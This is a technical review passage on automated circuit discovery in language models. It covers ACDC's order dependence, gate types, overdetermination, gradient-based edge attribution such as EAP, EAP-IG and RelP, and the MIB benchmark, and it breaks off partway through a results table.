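The search returns {B, C, D} if it tests A before B, and {A, C, D} if it tests B first. Either circuit alone gives an output of 2, so both are faithful, but neither is complete. For example, corrupting B, C and D in the full network still leaves an output of 1, because A is intact. Repeating the search in the same order returns the same circuit, so the result looks stable.

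Testing each component separately fails in a different way:

| Component | Output when it alone is corrupted (2 if none is) | Output when it alone is restored (0 if none is) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 |

Ablating single components finds only C and D, while restoring single components finds only A and B. Both columns show single-component patching scores, which van Breda and Acar call direct logit attribution. Under the standard definition of that term, all four components would score zero, because they affect the output only through the maximum and the product.

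Conmy and colleagues built the first half of this network into a one-layer transformer. Two attention heads each write a 1, and an MLP block outputs 1 if it receives a 1 from at least one head. Their cumulative algorithm, ACDC, kept only one of the heads. The head importance score found neither, and subnetwork probing found one along with several parts that do nothing. Conmy and colleagues thought the problem had many easy fixes but were less sure which would help in real language models.

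The order of testing also affected ACDC's results on a trained model. ACDC normally tested the heads within a layer from the highest number to the lowest, but on the two-layer induction model, testing from lowest to highest gave better results. Heads within a layer run in parallel and their numbers are arbitrary, so there is no principled reason to prefer either order.

One remedy is to run the search in several orders and compare the resulting circuits. In the four-component network, every circuit contains C, D and either A or B, which correctly shows that A and B are interchangeable. Each search keeps only the last alternative it tests, so finding more alternatives takes more searches. With random orders, it takes three searches on average to find both members of a pair, and about 22 to find all members of a group of eight.

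### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In 2025, Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, gave a general account of which causes each kind of search recovers. They look at one receiving component at a time and classify the edges that enter it by how they combine:

- In an **AND gate**, the receiver affects the output only if every input is intact.
- In an **OR gate**, it has its full effect as long as at least one input is intact.
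- In an **ADDER gate**, each input contributes separately, and the effect shrinks with every input removed.

In the four-component network, A and B feed an OR gate, C and D feed an AND gate, and the output adds the two results.

A cumulative search can also run in the opposite direction, starting from the corrupted prompt and restoring one component at a time. If the output doesn't change, the search leaves the component restored and excludes it from the circuit. If the output changes, the search adds the component to the circuit and returns it to its corrupted value. In the example, restoring either A or B alone raises the output from 0 to 1, so both join the circuit. Restoring C changes nothing, so C stays restored. Restoring D then completes the product, so D joins. The result is {A, B, D}. Corrupting these three in the full network lowers the output to 0, but on their own they produce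 an output of only 1, compared with the original 2.

Chen and colleagues' analysis gives the same pattern for gates in general:

| Type of search | AND inputs found | OR inputs found | ADDER inputs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative ablation | All | One | All |
| Cumulative restoration | One | All | All |
| Ablating each edge separately | All | None | All |
| Restoring each edge separately | None | All | All |

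The smallest faithful circuit contains only one input to each OR gate, so searches that reward faithfulness and small size will tend to omit the others. Under the simplified completeness test, which ablates the whole circuit, the smallest complete circuit contains every input to each OR gate but only one input to each AND gate.

To look for these gates in GPT-2 Small, Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of search on the indirect object task. They labelled an edge AND if only the ablation search found it, OR if only the restoration search found it, and ADDER if both did. They then ablated one or two edges into the same receiver and used KL divergence to measure how much of the receiver's effect on the output remained.

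| Gate | Both edges intact | One ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 |

The labelling partly determines the middle column, because an edge is labelled OR only if it was dispensable in the ablation search. The last column is better evidence. Removing either OR edge alone worsens the result by 0.01, but removing both worsens it by 0.28.

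The heads' roles also fit the account. OR gates almost always received edges from heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates combined edges from heads with different roles, such as the duplicate token and previous token heads that an induction head needed.

The labelling rule can mislabel components when the searches are cumulative. In the four-component network, ablation returns {B, C, D} and restoration returns {A, B, D}. The rule correctly labels C as AND and A as OR, but it labels B and D as ADDER because both searches found them. Cumulative ablation keeps one input of an OR gate, and cumulative restoration keeps one input of an AND gate. In each case, the other search always finds the kept input too. The rule would label all four components correctly if the searches tested each one separately. Counts of gate types from ACDC may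 therefore include too many ADDER edges.

To recover all the gates, Chen and colleagues combine the two tests at every step. Their version of ACDC ablates an edge in the clean run, restores it in the corrupted run, and adds the two changes in divergence. It removes the edge only if the sum is below the threshold. Each component of the four-component network changes the output by 1 in one of the two runs, so the search keeps all four, whatever order it tests them in. It removes components that do nothing, because they change neither run. The combined search takes at most twice as long as the original.

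Chen and colleagues compared circuits of equal size on three tasks: indirect objects, Greater-Than, and agreement in sentences such as "Many girls insulted themselves". They removed each circuit from GPT-2 Small and measured how far its predictions moved. A larger divergence and a lower accuracy mean that the circuit contained more of what the model uses. These are ACDC's results for indirect objects:

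| Edges in circuit | Divergence: ablation search | Divergence: restoration search | Divergence: combined search | Accuracy: ablation search | Accuracy: combined search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 73% | 63% |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 53% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 40% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 1.34 | 1.42 | 1.46 | 26% | 21% |

The combined search never does worse, but its lead is modest given reported margins of 0.1 to 0.2 on the divergences, and restoration alone accounts for most of the gain. The combined circuits have a clearer advantage in faithfulness, where they did about as well as the ablation circuits and much better than the restoration circuits. They also varied less between random seeds.

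The combined test still fails when an OR gate feeds an AND gate, as in this network:

$$\text{output} = \max(A, B) \times C$$

In a circuit where the output needs C and at least one of A and B, ablating A or B alone changes nothing because the other is intact, and restoring either alone changes nothing because C is corrupted. A search that tries both ablation and restoration on each component therefore removes whichever of A and B it tests first. Separate ablation and restoration searches can do better. If the restoration search tests C first, C stays restored, and restoring either A or B then changes the output. Chen and colleagues note that a restoration search can miss OR gates below AND gates, depending on the order of testing. Their map of the indirect object circuit appears to contain this arrangement, since the name movers need both S-inhibition heads and induction heads, and each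 S-inhibition head can rely on any of several induction heads.

Circuits can also contain XOR gates, which are active when exactly one of their two inputs is active. Ablating or restoring either input alone changes the gate's output, so the labelling rule would label both inputs ADDER, even though ablating both changes nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot identify XOR gates.

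They reject the more direct solution of testing combinations of components because the number of combinations grows exponentially. They raise the same objection to varying the order of the tests. The objection rules out testing every combination, but trying a few extra orders only multiplies the computation by a small number. Testing only pairs requires an intermediate amount of computation. GPT-2 Small has about 12,000 pairs of heads and MLP blocks, which is manageable, but its 32,923 edges form about 540 million pairs.

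### Overdetermination

Philosophers of causation call what happens with A and B overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes and each is sufficient alone. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that interpretability research has this problem because of the theory of causation it assumes. In David Lewis's 1973 version of that theory, an event E depends on C if E would occur when C does and would not occur without C, and an ablation tests the second condition.

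In the standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either had not thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. The breaking therefore depends on neither throw, but it seems wrong to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

Mueller expects similar cases in networks because a component's output often levels off as its input grows. If either of two neurons can push a third close to that plateau, removing just one makes little difference. This can happen even when the two neurons have different functions. For example, if one detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both feed a component that predicts country names, they may look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions about countries. More varied prompts would distinguish them, but changing the order of the search could not.

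In preemption, a related case, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Mueller counts backup heads as an example, since they take over when the name movers are missing. According to Mueller, ablation would find the first cause, and would find the second only after the first was removed. That is too optimistic when the backup compensates almost fully, as it does for the name movers, because the first cause is then hard to detect too.

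A search over whole components can put the cause in the wrong place when one component preempts another. Suppose component P adds 1 to the output, and a later component K adds 1 only if P is missing. A search that works backward from the output removes K first, because K is inactive, and then has to keep P, because removing both would lower the output. A search that works forward removes P first, because K takes over and the output doesn't change, and then has to keep K. The resulting circuit contains only K, which contributes nothing in the intact model. ACDC avoids this mistake in either direction because it removes edges instead of whole components. When it cuts P's edge to the output, K still receives P's output and stays inactive, so the model's output falls.

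Mueller's second argument is that an outcome may not depend on every earlier link in the chain of causes that led to it. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker sees it and ducks, and the hiker survives. Surviving depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but surviving did not depend on the boulder. Similarly, an early component can have little effect on the output but still influence a later component that matters. Any search that judges components by their effect on the final output will tend to drop the early component, even though it is needed to explain the later one.

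Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Mueller and several colleagues had earlier found a circuit that the model uses to continue numbered lists. The circuit is made of features, which are directions in the model's activations identified by a separately trained network. A layer 3 feature that represents "the next number" had no incoming edges, so the circuit didn't explain what activates it. When Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target, the new circuit contained detectors for particular numbers in layer 0, lists of numbers in layer 1 and increasing sequences in layer 2. It also contained features that respond to numbers inside citations, which probably reflect the prompts more than a general ability to count. Tracing every intermediate component this way would soon make a circuit too large to read.

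For redundant causes, Mueller recommends counting a component as a cause if removing it harms the behaviour or if injecting its activation produces it. Heimersheim and Nanda had proposed something similar, and Chen and colleagues' combined search implements the idea.

Mueller argues that even a few causes missing from a circuit may matter, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would bias the omissions. Effects in a network come in degrees, so two redundant components should each show at least a small effect. But a search that applies a threshold uses that effect only to decide whether to keep or remove a component.

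Mueller conceded in 2024 that no one had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and expected the effects of parallel causes usually to add up, which would leave each cause detectable. Chen and colleagues' OR edges look like a case of simultaneous overdetermination, at least in GPT-2 Small. Ablating one edge changes only the receiver's input, so the component at the start of the other edge cannot be changing its output to compensate, and each edge must already have been supplying enough on its own.

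### Components that lower the correct answer's score

A search that rewards performance will discard components that work against the correct answer. Add a component N to the first network that subtracts 1 from the output, which brings the clean output down to 1:

$$\text{output} = \max(A, B) + C \times D - N$$

Removing N raises the output to 2, so a search that rejects a removal only when the output falls will remove N. If the search accepts any circuit that keeps at least 80% of the original output, it can then remove A without lowering the output, followed by C and D, which lowers the output to 1. The remaining circuit, {B}, matches the full network's output exactly but contains only one of the five components.

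This explains why the negative name movers are hard to find. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC never recovered them at any threshold when it used the logit difference. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at a very small threshold. At 0.00398, it kept 443 edges, including some that involve both negative heads. It also kept heads missing from the hand-found circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues treat these as extraneous, though the original manual search may have missed some of them.

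A search using KL divergence finds negative components only at low thresholds, partly because raising the confidence of an already confident model produces less divergence than lowering it by the same number of logits. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the correct one leads by 3.5 logits. Removing a head that helps by 2 logits lowers the lead to 1.5 and produces a divergence of 0.113. Removing a head that hurts by 2 logits raises the lead to 5.5 but produces a divergence of only 0.033, because the model already gave the correct answer 97% of the probability. At the threshold of 0.0575 that Conmy and colleagues used for their main circuit, the search would keep the first head and discard the second, although removing either one shifts the lead by the same amount.

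Another option is to reward a logit difference close to the full model's value. Conmy and colleagues found this unstable. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the subgraph's logit difference varied between 1.5 and 5.0. Suppose the full model's value is 3.55 and the subgraph has reached 5.0. Removing a head that helps by 1.4 brings the subgraph to 3.6, so the rule rewards removing a useful head. It would have kept that head if the subgraph had started below 3.55, which makes the result depend even more on the search order. They also tried removing an edge only if the logit difference changed little in either direction. On the indirect-object task, this did worse than maximising the logit difference. They concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed of the measures they tried.

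### Small losses that add up

ACDC compares each removal with the state just before it, so a limit on each step does not limit the total. Suppose that 40 weak components each add 0.04 to the output of the original four-component network, which brings it to 3.6. Even with the tolerance reduced from 0.5 to 0.05, the search can remove all 40, because each removal lowers the output by only 0.04. Together, the removals lower the output by 1.6, or 44%. The docstring circuits that ACDC found show the same effect.

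A natural fix is to compare the whole remaining circuit with the full model at every step. Iterative patching does this with its 80% floor. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a fixed tolerance on the difference between the circuit's output and the model's. If the total tolerance is 0.5, the search can remove 12 of the 40 weak components, which changes the output by 0.48, but must keep the other 28. This limits the error but makes the result depend on order again, because the 28 weak components it keeps are no more important than the 12 it removed and were kept only because they came later in the sequence.

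### Early removals that trap the search

A removal can also rule out a better circuit that the search has not yet considered. In the following network, A is enough to produce the output, and so are E and F together:

$$\text{output} = \max(A, E \times F)$$

If the search tests A first, it removes A and must then keep both E and F. If it tests E first, it removes E and F and keeps only A. Further sweeps through the remaining components cannot restore A once it has been removed. Van Breda and Acar say they search over all components at once because this dependence on order can lead to larger or incorrect circuits.

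Repeated sweeps, like those of iterative patching, can remove components that the first sweep had to keep. If the search continues until no single removal passes the test, it produces what Hadad and colleagues call a locally minimal circuit, which fails if any one component is removed. In the worst case, the number of tests grows with the square of the number of components, whereas a single sweep needs only one test per component.

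A locally minimal circuit can still be far too large. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1. Six components feed an XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| $v_1$ | $x_2$ |
| $v_2$ and $v_3$ | $x_1$ |
| $v_4$ and $v_5$ | 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, otherwise 0 |
| $v_6$ | Always 0 |

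The two matching pairs cancel, so the output is $x_2$, and $v_1$ alone would be enough. A search that removes one component at a time can discard only $v_6$. Removing $v_2$ without $v_3$ leaves an unmatched $x_1$ in the sum, and the same problem arises for the other pair. The search therefore stops at five components, regardless of the order or the number of sweeps. To avoid this, it would have to remove both components of a pair together.

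This problem cannot arise if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose the search keeps component $i$ because the circuit failed without it. The final circuit without $i$ is a subset of the circuit that failed, so it must fail too. The same holds for every smaller subset of the final circuit. A single sweep therefore guarantees that no group of components can be removed, and further sweeps would change nothing.

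The indirect object circuit does not satisfy this condition. The smaller version, without the backup and negative heads, came closer to the model's logit difference than the full version. If the tolerance for faithfulness lies between the two versions' gaps from the model, adding the missing heads turns a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one. Hadad and colleagues obtain monotonicity by requiring much more of a circuit. It must stay close to the model for every input within a continuous range, and for every set of replacement activations within another range that covers the first. The activations must also be free to combine in any mixture.

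Even a monotonic test does not guarantee the smallest circuit. In the network where A can replace both E and F, {E, F} passes every check because removing either component breaks it. To get closer to the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for blocking sets, groups of components whose corruption breaks every circuit. In the original four-component network, with a total tolerance of 0.5, the smallest blocking sets are {C}, {D} and {A, B}. A faithful circuit needs at least one member of each, so the smallest possible circuits are {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}. The list of blocking sets also shows directly that A and B are interchangeable, which neither circuit shows on its own.

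They tested this on image-recognition networks, with blocking sets of up to three components. The sets gave a lower limit on the size of a circuit. In some runs the ordinary one-sweep search found a circuit of exactly that size, so early removals do not always prevent it from finding a smallest possible circuit. The method is hard to extend to language models because the formal verification it relies on cannot yet handle models of that size. Even with an ordinary faithfulness test instead, there would be about 630,000 groups of up to three heads and MLP blocks to test in GPT-2 Small. Groups of three would also be too small for the name movers, because eight backup heads can take over their work.

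## Scoring every connection at once

ACDC runs the model about once per edge, which makes it too slow for large networks. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes, one on the clean prompt and one on the corrupted prompt, and one backward pass. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) introduced EAP by applying Neel Nanda's attribution patching to the edges of the graph. Unlike standard direct logit attribution (DLA), EAP also counts an edge's influence through later components.

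### A gradient in place of a patch

Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the clean prompt and $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one. Component $v$ reads the sum of its parents' outputs, so removing the edge from $u$ to $v$ shifts $v$'s input by $\delta = z'_u - z_u$. Let $L(x)$ be the metric, such as the logit difference, when $v$'s input is $x$ and every later component recomputes. A Taylor expansion gives

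$$L(x + \delta) = L(x) + \delta \cdot \nabla_v L + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \dots$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient with respect to $v$'s input and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. EAP drops everything after the first-order term and uses it as the estimated change:

$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v L$$

An ordinary backward pass produces the gradient at every component's input. All the edges into a component $v$ share the same gradient, because $v$'s input is a plain sum, so scoring each edge takes only one dot product. The circuit then consists of the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

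EAP and standard DLA are nearly the same for an edge that runs straight to the output. If the normalisation scale is frozen, the gradient of the logit difference is the direction $d/\sigma$ from the DLA formula, and the EAP score is the DLA score of the corrupted output minus that of the clean output. For any other edge, the gradient covers every route from $v$ to the logits. EAP scores can therefore include the indirect effects of the S-inhibition and previous token heads in the IOI circuit, which DLA misses.

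The estimate is accurate when the metric changes at a steady rate between the clean and corrupted values. Suppose a name mover head divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and let $x$ be the gap between the two attention scores. The softmax gives "Mary" a share of $p = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. If the head adds 2 to the logit difference when it attends only to "Mary" and subtracts 2 when it attends only to "John", its contribution is $4p - 2$, with slope $4p(1-p)$ in $x$. The table compares an edge that supplies a small part of the gap with one that supplies all of it.

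| | Removing the edge takes $x$ from 0.5 to 0.3 | Removing the edge takes $x$ from 6 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to "Mary" | 62.2% to 57.4% | 99.8% to 50% |
| Slope at the clean value | 0.940 | 0.0099 |
| EAP estimate | −0.188 | −0.059 |
| True change | −0.192 | −1.990 |

The first estimate is within about 2% of the true change, but the second is too small by a factor of more than 30. At $x = 6$ the head already gives "Mary" almost all its attention, so a slight change in $x$ makes hardly any difference, and EAP extrapolates that slope all the way to $x = 0$. An edge can therefore be responsible for the head's entire contribution and still get a score close to zero.

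Zero gradients also prevent EAP from using KL divergence, the metric that worked best for ACDC. On the clean run, the divergence from the full model is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero for every edge. Syed and colleagues used each task's own metric instead.

### Poor estimates that still found circuits

To check the scores, Syed and colleagues patched the edges of the small docstring model one at a time. EAP's estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects, and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.53, which suggests that EAP made effects look about twice as large as they were. For the worst outliers, Syed and colleagues moved each edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the starting slope exaggerated the total effect, whereas in the saturated attention head it understated the effect.

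EAP nevertheless matched circuits found by hand better than ACDC did overall. Of the three tasks (IOI, Greater-Than and docstring), EAP had the largest area under the ROC curve on two, and ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. To recover a circuit, a method only has to rank the right edges above the cut-off, and doubling every estimate would not change the ranking.

Using absolute scores probably helped too. EAP gives a high rank to any edge with a large effect, even one that works against the correct answer, unlike ACDC with the logit difference. On IOI, edges from the name movers mostly had negative scores, because removing them would lower the logit difference, and edges from the negative name movers mostly had positive ones. Scores for edges from earlier groups, including the S-inhibition heads, were centred on zero. Only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had scores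 beyond ±0.25.

These results share the weaknesses of the hand-found circuits used as the standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that running ACDC on the subgraph EAP had selected gave better results on the docstring task than EAP alone, and they recommend this order for future searches. EAP quickly removes most of the edges, and ACDC's cumulative search then tests the rest with real interventions. However, ACDC cannot recover an edge that EAP removed because it wrongly scored it near zero.

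### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed saturation by taking the gradient at several points. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the token embeddings of the clean prompt, $e$, with those of the corrupted prompt, $e'$. It runs the model on $m$ different blends and averages the gradients:

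$$\text{EAP-IG}(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

Hanna and colleagues used $m = 5$. In the saturated example, if $x$ rises from 0 to 6 in proportion to the blend, the five slopes are 0.71, 0.31, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01. Their average is 0.23, which gives an estimate of −1.39, compared with −0.06 from EAP. With 50 steps, the estimate would be −1.93, close to the true −1.99. The blended prompts also have a nonzero KL divergence from the clean one, so EAP-IG can use that metric.

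Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness rather than overlap with earlier circuits. A faithfulness of 1 matches the full model's performance, and 0 matches its performance on the corrupted prompts. On six tasks with GPT-2 Small, they compared circuits found by EAP and EAP-IG with circuits built from exact patching scores, which both methods estimate.

- On agreement between subjects and verbs ("The keys on the cabinet are"), EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had given a low score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, without which the rest of the circuit could not work. The other methods kept that edge.
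- On naming a country from its capital, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's by at least 0.2 at every size. On Greater-Than, the gap was about 0.1 for small circuits.
- On naming the category a word belongs to, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while EAP's circuit of that size reached only about half the full model's performance.
- On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference. Circuits from exact patching scores quickly passed 0.8.

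On the category task, EAP-IG's circuits outperformed even those from exact patching, but Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG may have left out important heads that work against the correct answer.

Both gradient methods produced circuits that shared many components with hand-found ones, so high overlap did not guarantee faithfulness. A circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still fail because it lacks one essential edge. Hanna and colleagues found the same problem when they ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Across all pairs of tasks, component overlap had a 0.86 correlation with faithfulness, but moderate overlap did not predict it well. The capital and category circuits had an overlap of 0.58 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit). Overlap is the same in both directions, but the category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital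 task, while the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task.

EAP-IG's advantage over EAP comes mainly from doing better among the top 50 or so edges, where mistakes can break a circuit. It ranked the full list of edges less accurately than EAP did. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with true patching scores on every task, higher than EAP's, but its total error was not consistently lower.

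### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) avoids the extra runs by changing the backward pass. It keeps the activation difference from attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining a network's predictions. That method passes the output score back through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs, using rules meant to keep the total constant.

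One rule concerns the activation function in GPT-2's MLP neurons, which turns an input $x$ into $x\,\Phi(x)$. The factor $\Phi(x)$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. At $x = -0.75$ the function is at its lowest point, −0.17, and its slope is almost zero. Changing $x$ to 0 raises the output by 0.17, but a gradient estimate of the change is less than 0.001. RelP holds $\Phi(x)$ constant at its original value, here 0.227, and gets the correct answer, $0.75 \times 0.227 = 0.17$. The rule is exact only for a patch that sets the input to zero. If the patch changes $x$ to 1, the output rises by 1.01, but RelP estimates 0.40.

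RelP also treats the normalisation scale as a constant, as standard DLA does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues let attention patterns change in their experiments, so RelP scores could include effects on where a head attends. They compared attribution patching and RelP with true patching effects on 100 IOI prompts. They scored whole attention and MLP outputs, not edges, and the table shows the correlations.

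| Model | Attention: attribution patching | Attention: RelP | MLP: attribution patching | MLP: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

The gains are largest for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models. Attribution patching was slightly better on attention in GPT-2 Small. RelP's correlations were much lower in Qwen2 7B, the largest of the eight models tested. On subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, the circuits that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built with RelP were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps. RelP needed only one backward pass, but each new architecture needs a suitable set of rules.

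### Correcting the estimates

Two studies from 2026 measure the error of attribution patching and try to correct it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a patch. The curvature of that response was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the patched component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the patched component therefore helps little.

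They correct this by computing the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, which takes one more backward pass for each component. When the patch is large, they split it into several steps and apply the correction at each one. In the saturated attention example, a single second-order step moves the estimate only from −0.06 to −0.24, because the curve is nearly flat and nearly straight where it starts. Using five steps brings the estimate to −1.95.

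Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

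Five steps nearly remove the error on IOI in two of the models. In Pythia, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. On factual recall, where the corrupted prompt has one token swapped for a random one, the correction barely helps.

Better estimates can change which heads a circuit includes. Head 4.11, a previous token head in the IOI circuit, ranked 7th by its true patching effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved the head up to 12th. A search that kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it without the correction.

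The second approach measures a few effects exactly and uses the errors it finds to correct the other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that many errors on a single prompt have the same sign. They patch a sample of components, take the median error, and add it to the estimate for every component they haven't patched. They use their remaining measurements to patch the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using all the measurements on the largest estimates.

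Errors also recur from one prompt to the next. By learning each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts, Zhang and colleagues reduced the error in its average effect on factual recall by 75% to 79%, without patching any of the new prompts. The method is only worthwhile for long analyses, because it takes a few thousand prompts to make up for the initial measurements. They also point out that accurate effects for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

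### Carrying attribution upstream

Standard DLA attributes the output only to components that write to the final residual stream. Two other methods apply a similar attribution at every step back to the input.

Information flow routes (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) compare the vector that one component writes with the vector that a later component reads. If the two are very similar, which suggests that the first component supplied much of the second one's input, the edge between them joins the circuit (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025, *MIB*). The method needs no corrupted prompt or intervention, and it can include components that act early in the sentence, which DLA at the last token cannot. But unlike DLA, it does not measure a component's effect on a particular answer. A component can supply most of another's input without that contribution affecting the choice between "Mary" and "John".

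The attribution graphs in Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) connect learned features rather than heads and MLP blocks. The researchers train a replacement for the model's MLP blocks, made of features that are each active on few inputs and are easier to interpret than neurons. For a given prompt, they fix the attention patterns and normalisation scales at the values from the original model, and add error terms wherever the replacement's output differs from the original. The input to a feature $t$ is then a linear sum over earlier features:

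$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t} + \text{other terms}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of all the direct connections from $s$ to $t$. The other terms come from the input tokens, the error terms and fixed biases. Each product $a_s w_{s \to t}$ becomes an edge in the graph. The arithmetic is the same as in standard DLA, except that the targets include the input of every feature as well as the logits.

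A feature that writes nothing in the direction of the answer can now get credit for activating a later feature. The fixed attention patterns also carry contributions from one position to another, so features early in the sentence can appear in the graph.

Like DLA, though, the graph cannot show why a head attended where it did. In the IOI circuit, it would leave out the signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, which EAP counts because its gradient passes through the attention pattern. The graph also omits effects through the normalisation scale. If a later feature erases an earlier one's contribution, the earlier feature keeps its full edge to the output, although the graph also shows the opposing edge. Every edge is a direct effect in a replacement model, so a researcher still has to intervene on the original model to check whether it uses the same route.

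### One score for each edge

All these methods score each edge while every other edge is still in the network. Only then do they choose a circuit, and they don't recalculate the scores after removing most of the edges. In this respect they resemble single-component patching more than cumulative search.

A smooth version of the earlier four-component network, in which A and B are redundant and C and D need each other, shows the consequences:

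$$\text{output} = (A + B - AB) + C \times D$$

As before, every component has a value of 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The values in the EAP-IG column are for the case where the method takes many steps and each component changes in proportion to the blend.

| | True change when patched alone | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| C or D | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |

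EAP matches the patching effects exactly here, so it also misses A and B. In the Taylor expansion, the loss from removing both comes entirely from the cross term between them. Zhang and Wang leave such terms out of their correction because the number of computations needed to measure them all grows with the square of the number of components.

EAP-IG does better because blending the prompts changes all the components at once. Halfway between the prompts, A and B are both 0.5, so neither makes the other unnecessary and each has a gradient of 0.5. But each component's score shrinks as more components do the same job. Eight interchangeable heads with a joint effect of −1 would each score −0.125, and all eight could fall below a cut-off that a single head with an effect of −0.2 would pass. The second head's score also doesn't fall once the first is in the circuit, so a researcher cannot tell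 from the ranking that one of them would be enough.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) to compare discovery methods under the same conditions. Its circuit track has four tasks: IOI, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions in easy and hard versions. The language models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues also trained a separate model to perform IOI with a known circuit, so they could check which edges a method gets right.

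Each method produces circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. For a circuit $\mathcal{C}_k$ with a share $k$ of the edges, faithfulness $f$ is 1 if the circuit matches the full model's logit difference and 0 if it does no better than a model with everything ablated. The benchmark combines the results for all sizes in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)|\,dk$$

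The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that favour the correct answer strongly, so higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures departures from the full model in either direction, so 0 is best. The table covers some of the combinations. Its first column of numbers gives the area under the ROC curve for the known circuit, where higher is better, and the other columns give CMD. A dash marks a test that Mueller and colleagues did not run, usually because it would have taken too much time or memory.

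| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen, IOI | Qwen, colours | Llama, IOI | Llama, easy science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
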